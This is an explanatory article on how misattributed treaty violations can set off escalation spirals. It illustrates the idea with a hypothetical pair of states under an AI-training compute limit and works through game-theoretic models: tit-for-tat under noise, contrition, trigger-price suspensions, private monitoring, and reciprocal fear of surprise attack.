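# Escalation spirals triggered by misattributed violations

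## How a wrong accusation can start a spiral

Rivals sometimes refrain from a dangerous act because each has threatened to punish the other for it. Such threats work only if the punishment is for a real violation and falls on the party that committed it. If one side punishes a rival that kept to the rule, the rival may retaliate, and the first side may take the retaliation as further proof of guilt. The two can then keep retaliating until neither holds back any more. Political scientists developed most of this theory during and after the Cold War, with armies and nuclear weapons in mind. No such spiral over an AI project is on record, so the following case is hypothetical.

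Two powers, Arvia and Belmark, agree not to train any AI model with more than a fixed amount of computing. Each fears that the other will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work, and each has warned that it will sabotage the data centres of a cheat. One spring, Arvia's intelligence service notices a new power line and a large cooling plant at a remote site in Belmark, and learns of a bulk purchase of chips. Its analysts report a secret project to build AGI in breach of the limit, but the site is actually a weather-forecasting centre. Arvia's government plants malicious code in the cooling system, and the machines burn out. Belmark's leaders know they had no such project, so they conclude that Arvia wants to cripple their computing industry. They black out one of Arvia's data centres and begin a training run above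 the limit in case the next attack is worse. Arvia's analysts find that run within weeks and take it as confirmation of their original report.

The agreement in this story is a restraint regime, a written or tacit arrangement in which rivals each hold back from an act as long as the others do. A violation is an act that breaks the restraint, and attribution is deciding whether a violation took place and who committed it. Arvia's analysts accused Belmark of something it had not done, which is a misattributed violation. Belmark's blackout is counter-retaliation, a punished party's response to its punishment. If Arvia answers the blackout and Belmark answers that, the two are in an escalation spiral, a series of responses in which each act gives the other side a reason to respond at the same or a higher level. The threat of sabotage also appears in a real proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction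 (MAIM), under which states would deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

### Nothing happened, or somebody else did it

Arvia's analysts raised a false alarm by reporting a violation that never took place. Only Belmark's leaders are in a position to know this. No outsider can confess to a violation that didn't happen, so other governments have to choose between Arvia's evidence and Belmark's word. The agreement was also intact until Arvia tried to enforce it.

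The situation is different if a third power, Corland, did run a training job above the limit on machines rented in Belmark, and Arvia's analysts detect the run and blame Belmark. This is the error of the wrong culprit, a real violation blamed on a party that did not commit it, and it changes what each side believes. Corland's leaders know what Arvia got wrong, but they have a strong reason to keep quiet because a confession would bring the punishment down on them. Arvia's officials are more confident than in the earlier scenario, since they are right that a violation occurred. Belmark's leaders know that they are innocent but may not know that anyone broke the limit, in which case the whole charge looks to them like a fabrication.

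*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, by the game theorists Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, describes a hypothetical spiral that starts when a real attack is blamed on the wrong country. Someone steals plans for an American fighter jet, and the United States blames China and paralyses Chinese military networks for a week. The thieves turn out to be Iranians who had routed the theft through a Chinese server. When talk of a mix-up reaches Beijing, Chinese leaders take it for a pretext. They attack the power grid around Washington, several people die, and an American missile strike then kills two dozen Chinese coders. According to the paper, each element of this story has occurred in some form. The paper also names another error, detection failure, in which a real attack goes unnoticed and so provokes nobody. This error matters for the chain that follows because the same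 is true of an unnoticed punishment.

### From signal to punishment

The spiral begins when something innocent produces evidence that looks, from a distance, like evidence of a violation, and someone is watching for violations. Expectations strongly affect how people read such evidence. In a *World Politics* article, the political scientist Robert Jervis cited an experiment by Bruner and Postman in which people recognised playing cards more slowly when the suits and colours were reversed, and at first sometimes took the odd cards for normal ones. In the same way, an analyst who expects cheating may mistake a weather centre for a violation. Jervis did not think this necessarily irrational, because people have to fit new information to well-supported beliefs in order to reason at all, so even a careful analyst can get it wrong. Compliance is also hard to see, since keeping to a training limit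 produces nothing for a satellite to photograph. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) observed that threatening acts tend to be dramatic, while cooperative ones can pass for non-events.

Officials turn a signal into an accusation when they are confident enough to name someone. Baliga and colleagues trace that confidence to the features of the act itself and to the general picture of which rivals are active and capable. That general picture needs no fresh evidence, so if Arvia's officials already regard Belmark as the most likely cheat, a weak signal will be enough for them to accuse it. Asking Belmark helps little, because a guilty government would issue the same denial as an innocent one. Jervis saw the same difficulty with intercepted messages. Reading a rival's private telegrams might reassure a government, but a rival who expected them to be read could use them to deceive. The spiral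 can still stop at this point if Arvia's government lets the matter rest as a suspicion or if the agreement already gives inspectors a right of entry.

Then Arvia has to carry out its threat, partly to protect its reputation. Jervis argued that leaders who have committed to a policy also come to see it as necessary, and then to believe that it will succeed, even if this means distorting information about what others will do. Based on their game-theoretic model, Baliga and colleagues recommend that a government instead commit in advance to retaliate harder than it otherwise would when it is clear who attacked, and less when the attribution is ambiguous. They accept that this gives up some deterrence in exchange for fewer mistaken retaliations.

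Belmark must also recognise that the damage was sabotage and that Arvia was responsible. If its engineers blame a faulty pump, Belmark will not respond. According to Baliga and colleagues, Iranians spent more than a year blaming incompetence or domestic sabotage for the centrifuge failures that the Stuxnet worm was causing.

### Enforcement or aggression

Suppose that Belmark's leaders do recognise the sabotage. What happens next depends on how they interpret it. Arvia's leaders see it as enforcement, because they believe Belmark cheated and they had warned that they would respond. Belmark's leaders know of no violation that could have prompted it, so they conclude that it must be aggression and that the talk of a secret AGI project must be an excuse.

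Ordinary bias in judging others would widen the gap even if both sides had the same facts. A teaching handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, describes three steps in this bias. Policymakers underrate how aggressive their own conduct is, believe that the other side's behaviour forced it on them, and assume that the other side knows this. They therefore see hostility they provoked as unprovoked malice from an opponent who knows it is in the wrong and is only testing whether they are bluffing. A misattributed violation makes the third step much worse. Arvia's officials think that Belmark's leaders know about the secret project, so they conclude that the protests are insincere. Belmark's leaders may well assume that Arvia's spies are skilled enough to have seen that the site was harmless. Each side then credits the other with knowledge it lacks and mistakes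 the other's sincerity for bad faith.

Jervis (2001) pointed out in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss, and behaviour alone rarely shows which. A burnt-out data centre looks the same whether the attacker meant to uphold a treaty or to knock out a competitor. A security dilemma is a situation in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Scholars needed the archives to judge whether the Cold War was one, but Belmark's cabinet has to decide within days.

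Belmark may read Arvia's actions less harshly in two circumstances. Arvia may admit the error early and pay for the damage, though in Baliga and colleagues' story, talk of a mistake only deepened the suspicion. Or Belmark's leaders may not be quite sure of their own innocence. A head of government does not always know what a ministry or a private laboratory has been doing, and one who has to ask will be slower to call the charge a lie. Both are conjectures about an invented case, but they show that the asymmetry depends on what the accused government knows about its own side, as well as on what actually happened.

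### From reply to collapse

Belmark may still accept the loss. It will retaliate in turn only if it has the means to hurt Arvia and believes that doing nothing would be worse than replying. Jervis gave two reasons why that belief comes easily. First, contesting an issue puts influence and reputation at stake, so retreating later is more painful than retreating at the start. Second, people take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, as the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky found in experiments. Offered a sure $10 or a 20% chance of $55, most people take the $10. Faced with a sure loss of $10 or a 20% chance of losing $55, most gamble, although the gamble costs $11 on average. Someone who has just suffered a setback will likewise take unusual risks to recover what they had before. Jervis thought the danger was greatest when both sides feel that they are losing. After a false alarm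 both do, because Belmark has lost a data centre and Arvia believes that it is losing a race to a rival that cheats. Jervis inferred the behaviour of cabinets from experiments with small bets, but a cabinet has advisers and time that a laboratory subject lacks.

Other parties to the agreement will draw different lessons depending on whom they believe. If they trust Arvia's evidence, they will conclude that cheats are punished, and the regime may come out stronger. If they believe Belmark, they will conclude that compliance does not protect them, which gives them less reason to comply. In a simple model, a self-interested party keeps to the limit while its gain from cheating is smaller than the penalty multiplied by the difference between a cheat's chance of punishment and a complier's. Suppose a cheat has a 60% chance of being punished and a complier 10%, a difference of 50 points. If mistaken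 punishments raise the complier's chance to 40%, the difference shrinks to 20 points, and the same penalty deters two-fifths as much.

When the wrong country is blamed, the guilty one also learns from the error. Corland has seen Belmark blamed for Corland's violation. Baliga and colleagues conclude that greater suspicion of one adversary lowers suspicion of the others and tempts them to be bolder, so a country that gets worse at deterring one rival gets worse at deterring them all.

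The restraint collapses once enough parties stop expecting the others to hold back. In the invented case, Belmark's new training run goes a long way towards that by itself, because the accusation has produced the violation it alleged. Jervis, in *Psychology and Security*, thought the first question in most foreign-policy disputes was whether the hostility reflects a real conflict of interests or is at least partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. The danger is greatest under crisis instability, where the belief that the other side may strike is itself a reason to strike first, an argument that goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. If Arvia's generals come to expect an attack on all their data centres, they will think war is unavoidable and that their only choice is whether to strike first. Short of that, the regime can survive the dispute. Belmark could, for example, respond once, in kind,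 without breaking the training limit.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Arvia's cabinet has to decide what Belmark's blackout is evidence of. Jervis set out the two main answers in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, as the MIT OpenCourseWare handout summarises it, conflict grows out of punishment. One side punishes the other, wrongly expecting better behaviour. The other side, angry or frightened, widens its aims or becomes readier to use force. The first side then concludes that the punishment was too mild and adds more. Two states with only minor disagreements can reach war this way. In the deterrence model, conflict grows out of concessions. One side gives way in the hope of better behaviour, but the other takes this for weakness and asks for more. When the first side finally stands firm, the other does not believe it and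 goes too far.

Under the spiral model, the blackout means that Arvia has frightened a country with no designs on it, and the remedy is to stop and make amends. Under the deterrence model, it means that a cheat remains undeterred, and the remedy is a heavier blow. Each remedy is dangerous if the other model holds, because leniency rewards a real cheat and another blow gives an innocent country more reason to arm. Jervis held that the two camps disagree less about theory than about the other state's intentions. If so, Arvia cannot choose a remedy from general theory, because the choice depends on whether Belmark was cheating, and Arvia's analysts got that wrong. A government that has misattributed a violation will apply the deterrence model where the spiral model fits, and each reply from the accused will seem to confirm its choice.

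Jervis judged that states overestimate the hostility of others more often than they underestimate it, which favours caution. He was rightly tentative, since scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relations, and a state's intentions may be impossible to establish even with every record open. But according to the handout, concessions are riskier when the thing conceded is cumulative, so that having it makes the next gain easier. If advanced AI is like that, Arvia's officials have more reason to fear mistaken patience than they would in a dispute over a fishing bank. Jervis advised designing policies that combine threats with reassurance and do not fail disastrously if the assumption behind them is wrong, though he conceded that neither officials nor academics had fully worked out how to do this.

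### Spirals and their neighbours

Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* defines a spiral as a self-feeding process in which conflict behaviour by each side elicits more from the other. Had Arvia accepted the blackout as a consequence of its mistake, the exchange would have ended after one punishment and one reply, and there would have been no spiral. Van Evera separates spirals that come from tragic circumstances, where a state cannot make itself safe without threatening others, from spirals that come from blunders. In some blunders, a government wrongly believes that threats make others compliant; in others, it misjudges what its rival cares about. Arvia's blunder does not fit either description exactly, because its officials might be right about how cheats respond to threats and about Belmark's interests, and wrong only about what Belmark had done.

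Hostility that grows step by step may also come from a real conflict. Jervis warned that a spiral process does not prove the spiral model. His example was the United States and Japan in the 1930s, whose mounting threats mostly revealed goals that were already incompatible. If Arvia and Belmark were both set on dominating AI regardless of the agreement, the false alarm would have affected only when they clashed.

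An accidental war starts from a false warning, an unauthorised act or a mistaken belief rather than from a decision to go to war. It can start without any prior exchange between the two sides, as when a radar fault leads straight to a launch. A spiral may end in an accidental war or stop far short of any war. Jervis, writing about arms control, used the related idea of an inadvertent war, one that states could have avoided without sacrificing their core values. A war over a weather centre would be an example of an inadvertent war.

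Sometimes the accuser knows that the charge is false. A government that invents a violation to justify a war it wants has not misattributed anything, and the accused is right to call the charge a pretext. When the first attack comes, Belmark's leaders cannot easily tell a pretext from an honest mistake, but the accuser's response to an offer to open the site should help them do so. An honest accuser could gain from a visit, though it may distrust what it is shown, while a visit could only hurt an accuser that is protecting a pretext.

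## Models of repeated restraint when signals can be wrong

An honest accuser still needs a rule for responding to evidence that may be false. Since the 1980s, game theorists have compared such rules using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The game leaves out government ministries, pride and sabotage, but it lets theorists calculate how a given rate of false alarms affects each rule.

### The game and tit-for-tat

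In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either holds back or breaches. If both hold back, they earn 3 points each, and if both breach, they earn 1 each. If only one breaches, the breacher earns 5 and the other earns 0. Breaching earns more whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so two players who meet only once will both breach and earn 1 each instead of 3. When the same players meet repeatedly, a player who breaches in one round can lose points in later rounds, so holding back can earn more overall. Single decisions, such as whether to launch one strike on doubtful evidence, need other models.

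The best-known rule for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, in which a player holds back in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous in the 1980s through computer tournaments in which it did very well. A tit-for-tat player never breaches first, punishes every breach and returns to restraint as soon as the other side does. In Axelrod's first tournaments, the players saw each other's moves without error.

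The only way to punish in this game is to breach, so a punishment and an unprovoked violation are the same move. Players can distinguish them only by the history of the game. Belmark's leaders had the same difficulty with the burnt-out data centre.

### How one false alarm echoes

Suppose that Arvia and Belmark both play tit-for-tat. In round 2 both hold back, but Arvia's analysts wrongly report a breach by Belmark.

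| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arvia | holds back | holds back | breaches | holds back | breaches | holds back |
| Belmark | holds back | holds back | holds back | breaches | holds back | breaches |

In round 3, Arvia punishes the supposed breach, while Belmark, having seen nothing wrong, shows restraint. In round 4, Belmark copies Arvia's breach and Arvia copies Belmark's restraint, and they continue alternating this way indefinitely. Each earns 5 in one round and 0 in the next, averaging 2.5 instead of 3, even though both have followed their rules and only one mistake has occurred. An accidental but real breach would start the same alternation.

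A second mistake can end the feud or make it worse. In each round of the alternation, one side faces a breach and the other faces restraint. If the side facing the breach misses it, both sides hold back in the next round and the feud ends. If the side facing restraint mistakes it for a breach, both sides breach in the next round and keep doing so until one of them misses a breach.

Now suppose that each side misreads the other's move with the same small probability *e* in every round, whether that move was restraint or a breach. Arvia's move in round 5 copies Belmark's in round 4, which copied Arvia's in round 3, and so on back to the start. Let *c* be the probability that a given move in this chain is restraint. The next move is restraint if the given move was restraint and is read correctly, or if it was a breach and is misread. The probability that the next move is restraint is therefore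 (1 − *e*)*c* + *e*(1 − *c*), so the distance between the probability of restraint and one half is multiplied by 1 − 2*e* at every step. At an error rate of 1%, that distance halves in about 34 rounds. At 0.1%, halving it takes about 350 rounds, but in the long run the players still hold back only half the time.

The two moves in any one round belong to separate chains, and a mistake in one chain never affects the other. In the long run the four possible combinations (both hold back, both breach, only Arvia breaches, only Belmark breaches) are therefore equally likely. The average payoff falls to (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both players tossed a coin in every round. This value follows from a formula in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997).

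The result is worse if the only mistakes are false alarms. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (Herrera and Kydd, 2023) explains that the players then never recover from a breach, and the feud ends in permanent mutual breach. Tit-for-tat players therefore benefit from overlooked breaches, because nothing else ends their feuds. This is why tit-for-tat ranked first again when Axelrod briefly tested it with mistakes in both directions. Under tit-for-tat, an inspectorate that got better at catching breaches without reducing its false alarms would make feuds last longer.

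### Forgiving some breaches

One repair is to forgive at random. A generous tit-for-tat player always answers restraint with restraint but lets some apparent breaches pass. In Boerlijst and colleagues' version, the player forgives each apparent breach with a probability of one in three. Nobody has to find out who was right, so this works for false alarms, wrong culprits and accidents.

The payoffs limit how often a player can forgive breaches and still deter them. A player who breaches once and then returns to restraint gains 2 points at once (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 in the next round (0 instead of 3) if the other side punishes. If the other side forgives a fraction *g* of breaches, the expected loss is 3(1 − *g*). This deters a breach only if it is at least 2, so *g* can be at most one third. This calculation assumes patient players and accurate evidence.

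Suppose instead that 5% of acts of restraint look like breaches, that nobody misses a real breach, and that both sides forgive a quarter of the breaches they see. At each step in the chain of copies, restraint turns into a breach with probability 0.05 × 0.75, or 3.75%, and a breach turns back into restraint with probability 25%. In the long run, 25/(25 + 3.75) of the moves in the chain, or about 87%, are restraint. Under plain tit-for-tat, that share would fall to zero. Both sides show restraint in about 76% of rounds.

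However, Arvia can't limit its forgiveness to cases where Belmark is innocent, so a real cheat could also get away with any breach it lets pass. Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, found that this trade-off is general. The strategies that do best under noise are the most forgiving, but forgiveness also makes them easier to exploit.

### Contrition and its blind spot

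Contrition is meant to end feuds while still punishing every breach. Under this rule, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, both players start in good standing. A player who holds back is in good standing in the next round. So is a player in good standing who breaches against an opponent in bad standing, because that counts as fair punishment. Any other breach puts the breacher in bad standing. A contrite tit-for-tat player breaches only when it is in good standing and its opponent is not.

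Suppose a Belmark laboratory accidentally exceeds the training limit in round 2, and both governments recognise this. Belmark is now in bad standing. In round 3 Arvia breaches as punishment, and Belmark accepts it and holds back. In round 4 both are in good standing and hold back. Each side earns 5 points over rounds 2 and 3 instead of 6.

Contrition did very well in studies of mistakes in carrying out a choice. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) defined noise as random errors of this kind and compared generosity, contrition and a third rule, Pavlov. According to Herrera and Kydd's summary, both generosity and contrition coped well, and contrition was superior once errors affected more than 1% of moves. Boerlijst and colleagues simulated the evolution of populations, with a slightly higher reward for a lone breach. Of 100 populations that started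 with only constant breachers, 79 ended with contrite tit-for-tat or close variants.

All of these results apply to errors that the side making them knows about. Herrera and Kydd trace the distinction to a 1985 study by Downs, Rocke and Siverson, which separated problems of control, where a government's act is not what its leaders intended, from problems of perception, where the other side misreads the act. Herrera and Kydd's example of misperception is close to blaming the wrong culprit. A government fighting rebels suspects that a neighbouring state is arming them, though the neighbour knows it is innocent. Each new rebel attack strengthens the government's suspicion, but the rebels are getting their weapons elsewhere.

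If both sides are contrite and Arvia wrongly reports a breach in round 2, Arvia puts Belmark in bad standing and breaches in round 3 as a fair punishment. Belmark knows that it held back, so it sees this breach as unprovoked and puts Arvia in bad standing. Belmark punishes in round 4, Arvia sees another unprovoked breach and punishes in round 5, and the moves are the same as in the tit-for-tat table. Contrition fails here because each side believes throughout that its own standing is good and waits for the other to accept punishment.

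The rule would work if Arvia learned of its mistake in time. If its analysts discovered in round 4 that the site was a weather centre, Arvia would reclassify its punishment as an unprovoked breach, accept Belmark's reply and hold back in round 5. In a wrong-culprit case, Corland has the most reason for contrition but takes no part in the exchange.

### Rules that ignore who started it

Some strategies don't depend on who broke the rule, since the parties may never agree on that. One of them, tit for two tats, punishes only after two apparent breaches in a row, so a single false alarm has no effect. An opponent can exploit it by breaching every second round. Herrera and Kydd proposed a rule that they call Don't Look Back in Anger. A player who follows it punishes a lone breach, but returns to restraint after two rounds of mutual breach, or after its own lone breach is followed in the next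 round by one from its opponent. After Arvia's false alarm in round 2, Arvia breaches in round 3 and Belmark replies in round 4. Arvia then treats its gain and its loss as cancelling out and holds back in round 5, which ends the exchange.

Herrera and Kydd tested nine strategies in a computer tournament. One act of restraint in ten turned into a breach by accident, and one in ten looked like a breach to the other side. Each side received 5 for mutual restraint and 2 for mutual breach. A lone breach gave 6 to the side that breached and 1 to the other. Contrite tit-for-tat averaged 2.17 against a copy of itself, hardly better than constant mutual breach, while Herrera and Kydd's own strategy, Don't Look Back in Anger, averaged 3.89. When they let successful strategies multiply over 1,000 generations, Don't Look Back in Anger became the most common at most error rates, usually alongside tit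 for two tats and another forgiving strategy.

But forgetting makes a strategy easier to exploit. A constant breacher earned 3.18 against Don't Look Back in Anger and only 2.03 against tit for two tats. Herrera and Kydd also acknowledge that their payoffs favour strategies that return to cooperation, because mutual restraint scores much higher than mutual breach. Experimenters have studied whether people behave like any of these programs.

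Pavlov gets a similar result with a simpler rule. Each player holds back if both made the same move in the last round and breaches if they made different moves. After a false alarm in round 2, Arvia breaches alone in round 3. Both players see that their moves differed, so both breach in round 4. Their moves now match, so both hold back in round 5.

With these payoffs, however, Pavlov deters too little. A lone breach gains 2 points, and the round of mutual breach that follows loses 2 points but comes later, so anyone who discounts the future at all gains by breaching. Boerlijst and colleagues proposed Prudent Pavlov, which resumes restraint only after two rounds of mutual breach. This deters breaches as long as the next round counts for more than about 62% of the present one, and the rule still recovers from a false alarm. It does poorly against a player who always breaches, because it tries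 restraint every third round and loses points each time.

How well a repair works also depends on the rule the other side follows. In Boerlijst and colleagues' calculations, two Pavlov players average almost 3 points a round if errors are rare, and so do two contrite players when the errors are accidental. A Pavlov player and a contrite player average only about 2.33 against each other. Two governments could therefore each follow a sensible rule for limiting feuds and still get stuck in one. But a mismatch can also help. In Herrera and Kydd's tournament, contrite tit-for-tat averaged 3.87 against Don't Look Back in Anger, far more than against a copy of itself, because the more forgiving rule ended the feuds.

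### Price wars without cheats

Prudent Pavlov amounts to suspending the agreement for two rounds whenever something seems to have gone wrong. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) had already developed a theory of fixed suspensions to explain price wars in a cartel, a group of firms that restricts output to keep prices high. Each firm is tempted to produce more than its share, and none can observe the others' output. They see only the market price, which falls if someone cheats but also if demand is weak.

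In the model, the firms agree on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, all of them switch to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, then return to their restricted shares. Extra output makes a price war more likely, and this risk outweighs the gain from cheating, so each firm does best to comply. All the firms can work out that nobody is cheating, yet price wars still break out occasionally, only because demand is weak.

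Green and Porter explain why firms would punish themselves with a price war even when they know that everyone is innocent. If firms ignored low prices, cheating would carry no risk and no firm would have a reason to keep complying. Once a price war is under way, no single firm gains by staying out of it, because holding back alone is the worst position.

An objection is that the firms could agree to skip the price war. They would all be better off that day, but if they expected to do this every time, the threat of a price war would not deter cheating. Green and Porter show that no firm gains by acting alone, but this does not rule out a joint decision to call off the price war. Rival governments that were certain of each other's innocence would face strong pressure to call off retaliation in the same way.

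In this model, recurrent price wars help hold a cartel together, although economists had usually taken them as evidence that it was failing. A restraint regime that lapses and recovers several times may therefore be working as intended. Green and Porter's main example is American rail freight in the 1880s. They describe an industry in which the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks and each price war lasts ten weeks, figures close to Porter's own estimates for the railways. On average, forty normal weeks pass between price wars, so the cartel is in force about 80% of the time. They call this presumptive evidence that the railways fitted the model, but warn that the estimates could be biased.

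They also list demanding conditions. The industry must be stable, and its members must know each other's costs and watch the same signal. Members must also be unable to punish one firm separately, so any punishment falls equally on all of them. Rival states can single out a suspected violator and usually do. When Arvia saw the cooling plant, it destroyed a data centre rather than suspending the training limit for a while.

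### How long a suspension has to be

The original payoffs can be used to calculate how long a suspension has to be. Suppose that Arvia and Belmark both hear a public alarm, which goes off with probability 80% if one of them breaches and with probability *q* if neither does. The alarm does not show who, if anyone, breached. When it sounds, both suspend the limit for *n* rounds, earning 1 point each per round, and ignore further alarms until restraint resumes. Each player values a point in the next round at 0.9 of a point now.

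Without any agreement, both would earn 1 point a round forever, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Let *G* be the extra value of the agreement, measured at the start of a normal round. A suspension of *n* rounds delays this extra value, which reduces it by the fraction *x* = 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Two rounds reduce it by 19%, and four by about 34%.

A normal round adds 2 points to what the players would earn without the agreement, and a suspension follows with probability *q*. So *G* = 2 + 0.9(*G* − *qxG*), which gives *G* = 2/(0.1 + 0.9*qx*). This is Green and Porter's formula with the numbers filled in.

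A breach gains 2 points at once. It also raises the chance of a suspension from *q* to 0.8, at an expected cost of 0.9(0.8 − *q*)*xG*. The suspension deters if this cost is at least 2, and substituting for *G* turns the condition into

0.9*x*(0.8 − 2*q*) ≥ 0.1.

A higher false-alarm rate weakens deterrence in two ways. It narrows the gap between a cheat's chance of punishment and a complier's, as in the simple model of the Arvia and Belmark case, and it makes the agreement worth less, so there is less to lose by breaking it. At a rate of 5%, *x* must be at least 0.159, which requires a suspension of at least two rounds. At 20%, *x* must be at least 0.278, which requires four rounds because three reach only 0.271. Even an endless suspension can't push *x* above 1, so no suspension deters cheating when *q* exceeds about 34%.

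On average, 1/*q* normal rounds pass before an alarm, and *n* rounds of suspension follow it, so the share of time spent in restraint is 1/(1 + *nq*).

| False-alarm rate | Shortest suspension that deters | Share of rounds in restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 rounds | 100% |
| 5% | 2 rounds | 91% |
| 10% | 2 rounds | 83% |
| 20% | 4 rounds | 56% |
| 30% | 8 rounds | 29% |
| 34% | 25 rounds | 11% |
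| 35% or more | none | – |

Restraint becomes rare well before it becomes impossible. At 30%, the agreement still deters every breach, but it is suspended most of the time, even though nobody has cheated.

Permanent punishment would also deter violations at a 5% false-alarm rate, but the first false alarm, which comes after 20 rounds on average, would end restraint for good. The agreement has about an 8% chance of surviving 50 rounds. Measured by *G*, it is worth 13.8 points under permanent punishment and 18.4 under a two-round suspension. Suspending restraint for longer than necessary has the same drawback to a lesser degree. With a five-round suspension instead of a two-round one, the share of time in restraint would fall from 91% to 80%.

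Suppose that both sides play tit-for-tat and that each gets false alarms 5% of the time and misses 20% of breaches. Restraint is then copied as a breach with probability 5%, and a breach is copied as restraint with probability 20%. Each side therefore holds back 80% of the time, and both do so in 64% of rounds, compared with 91% under the suspension. If they missed only 5% of breaches, the two error rates would again be equal and the 64% would fall to 25%. Tit-for-tat also barely deters breaches here. A breach gains 2 points and loses an expected 0.9 × 0.75 × 3, or 2.025, to punishment, so a player could forgive only about 1% of breaches before the other gained by cheating. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, tit-for-tat no longer deters breaches, but a four-round suspension does.

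Reducing the temptation to cheat also helps. Suppose a lone breach were worth 4 points instead of 5, perhaps because the limit was looser or a cheat's head start was smaller. Two rounds of suspension would then be enough at a 20% false-alarm rate, and restraint would cover 71% of rounds instead of 56%. Green and Porter mention a similar adjustment for cartels, where the best arrangement gives up some profit in normal times in exchange for shorter and rarer price wars.

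### When each side has only its own evidence

The suspension needs a trigger that both sides can observe. Arvia's evidence about Belmark came from its own intelligence service, and Belmark did not know about the evidence. Game theorists call this private monitoring, in which each player receives imperfect information about the others' actions and doesn't see what information the others received.

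Suppose Arvia and Belmark each have a private alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the alarms go off independently. When both sides hold back, neither alarm sounds in 90.25% of rounds, only one sounds in 9.5%, and both sound in 0.25%. So in 38 of every 39 rounds with an alarm, one side believes something happened and the other is unaware of this. If the side that heard the alarm suspends its restraint, the other sees what looks like an unprovoked breach.

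Private alarms also remove the incentive to suspend. When an alarm is public, Arvia joins the suspension because it knows that Belmark has heard the same alarm and is about to suspend too. After a private alarm, Arvia expects Belmark to hold back in the next round, because Belmark has complied and probably heard nothing. If Arvia suspended now, it would be breaching alone against a partner who is holding back, which the threat of suspension was designed to make unprofitable. Arvia therefore does better to ignore its alarm. But if Belmark expects Arvia to ignore its alarms, Belmark can cheat without risk.

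Kandori's *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2001) attributes the difficulty of these games to the lack of common information, and notes that theorists had until then known little about them, in contrast to games with public signals. Heller dates the formal analysis to a 1997 paper by Sekiguchi, and reports that several later papers proved that players can get close to the full benefits of cooperation using only private evidence. In some of these proofs, each player acts on an estimate of whether the other is still cooperating, and the evidence must be quite accurate.

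In the most common solution, the belief-free equilibrium, players don't need this estimate, because each one's strategy is a best reply to the other's whatever the other may have seen. Boerlijst and colleagues describe simple strategies, for a game without errors, that suggest how this can work. These strategies, called equalizers, give every opponent the same average payoff. For example, a player might always hold back after being the only one to breach, never after being the only one to hold back, 80% of the time after mutual restraint, and 60% of the time after mutual breach. An opponent who always holds back will then meet restraint five-sixths of the time, and one who always breaches will meet it three-eighths of the time, but both will average 2.5 points.

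Two players who both use equalizers are in equilibrium because neither can gain by changing strategy. But Boerlijst and colleagues point out that neither loses by changing either, and if both change they will probably leave the equilibrium. Under a restraint regime built on this indifference, Arvia's cabinet would have to punish with exactly the right frequency when it had nothing to gain from doing so. Kandori later found an example in which a less restrictive kind of equilibrium does better than the belief-free ones, so these strategies are not always the best available. The theory establishes that cooperation on private evidence is possible, but it does not show that governments would achieve it.

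Rivals can also share their evidence. Theorists have found that cooperation is easier to sustain when players can tell each other what they observed. Trade agreements go further. Herrera and Kydd cite the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures, which identify the violations that a country may legitimately retaliate against. Even if a ruling is sometimes wrong, it works like the public alarm because both sides hear it and know when the retaliation should end. To get a ruling on Belmark's weather centre, Arvia would have to reveal how it learned of the power line and the chips, and its intelligence service might prefer to protect the source.

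## Models of crisis instability and of attack on uncertain evidence

Tit-for-tat and fixed suspension assume that a side that suffers a breach can respond in the next round. The assumption fails if one blow can destroy most of a rival's ability to respond. A government that fears such a blow has to decide whether to attack first, using whatever evidence it has.

### Reciprocal fear

Suppose that Arvia and Belmark could each wreck nearly all of the other's data centres in one night. If neither strikes, neither loses anything. A country that strikes first loses 60 points, because the victim can still do some damage in return and allies will object. The victim loses 100. If Arvia's leaders put the chance of a strike by Belmark at *p*, they expect to lose 100*p* points by waiting and 60 by striking, so they do better to strike once *p* is above 60%. If they are frightened enough, they will attack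 even a peaceful Belmark, although they have nothing to gain from it.

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players who both understood their predicament could still fall victim to their own expectations, without any panic. He suggested that a small initial chance of attack might grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side's fear compounds with its fear of what the other side fears. Schelling had trained as a Keynesian economic modeller, and a Keynesian multiplier works similarly, with one initial change setting off a series of smaller ones.

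Suppose Arvia and Belmark each put the chance that the other would strike out of pure ambition at 10%. Each must also allow for a strike out of fear. Neither knows exactly how much fear would lead the other to strike, so each assumes that every percentage point in the other's estimate of being attacked adds half a point to the chance of a strike. Arvia's estimate is then 10% plus half of Belmark's, and Belmark's is 10% plus half of Arvia's. Both come to 20%, twice the original figure but far below 60%.

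Then Arvia sabotages the weather centre. Belmark's leaders know they did nothing wrong, so they raise their estimate of Arvia's ambition to 30%. Arvia's leaders believe they have caught Belmark cheating and raise their estimate of Belmark's ambition to 25%. After Belmark blacks out a data centre in reply, they raise it again, to 35%.

| | Arvia's estimate of Belmark's ambition | Belmark's estimate of Arvia's ambition | Arvia's total estimate of a strike | Belmark's total estimate of a strike |
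|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accusation | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| After the sabotage | 25% | 30% | 53% | 57% |
| After the blackout | 35% | 30% | 67% | 63% |

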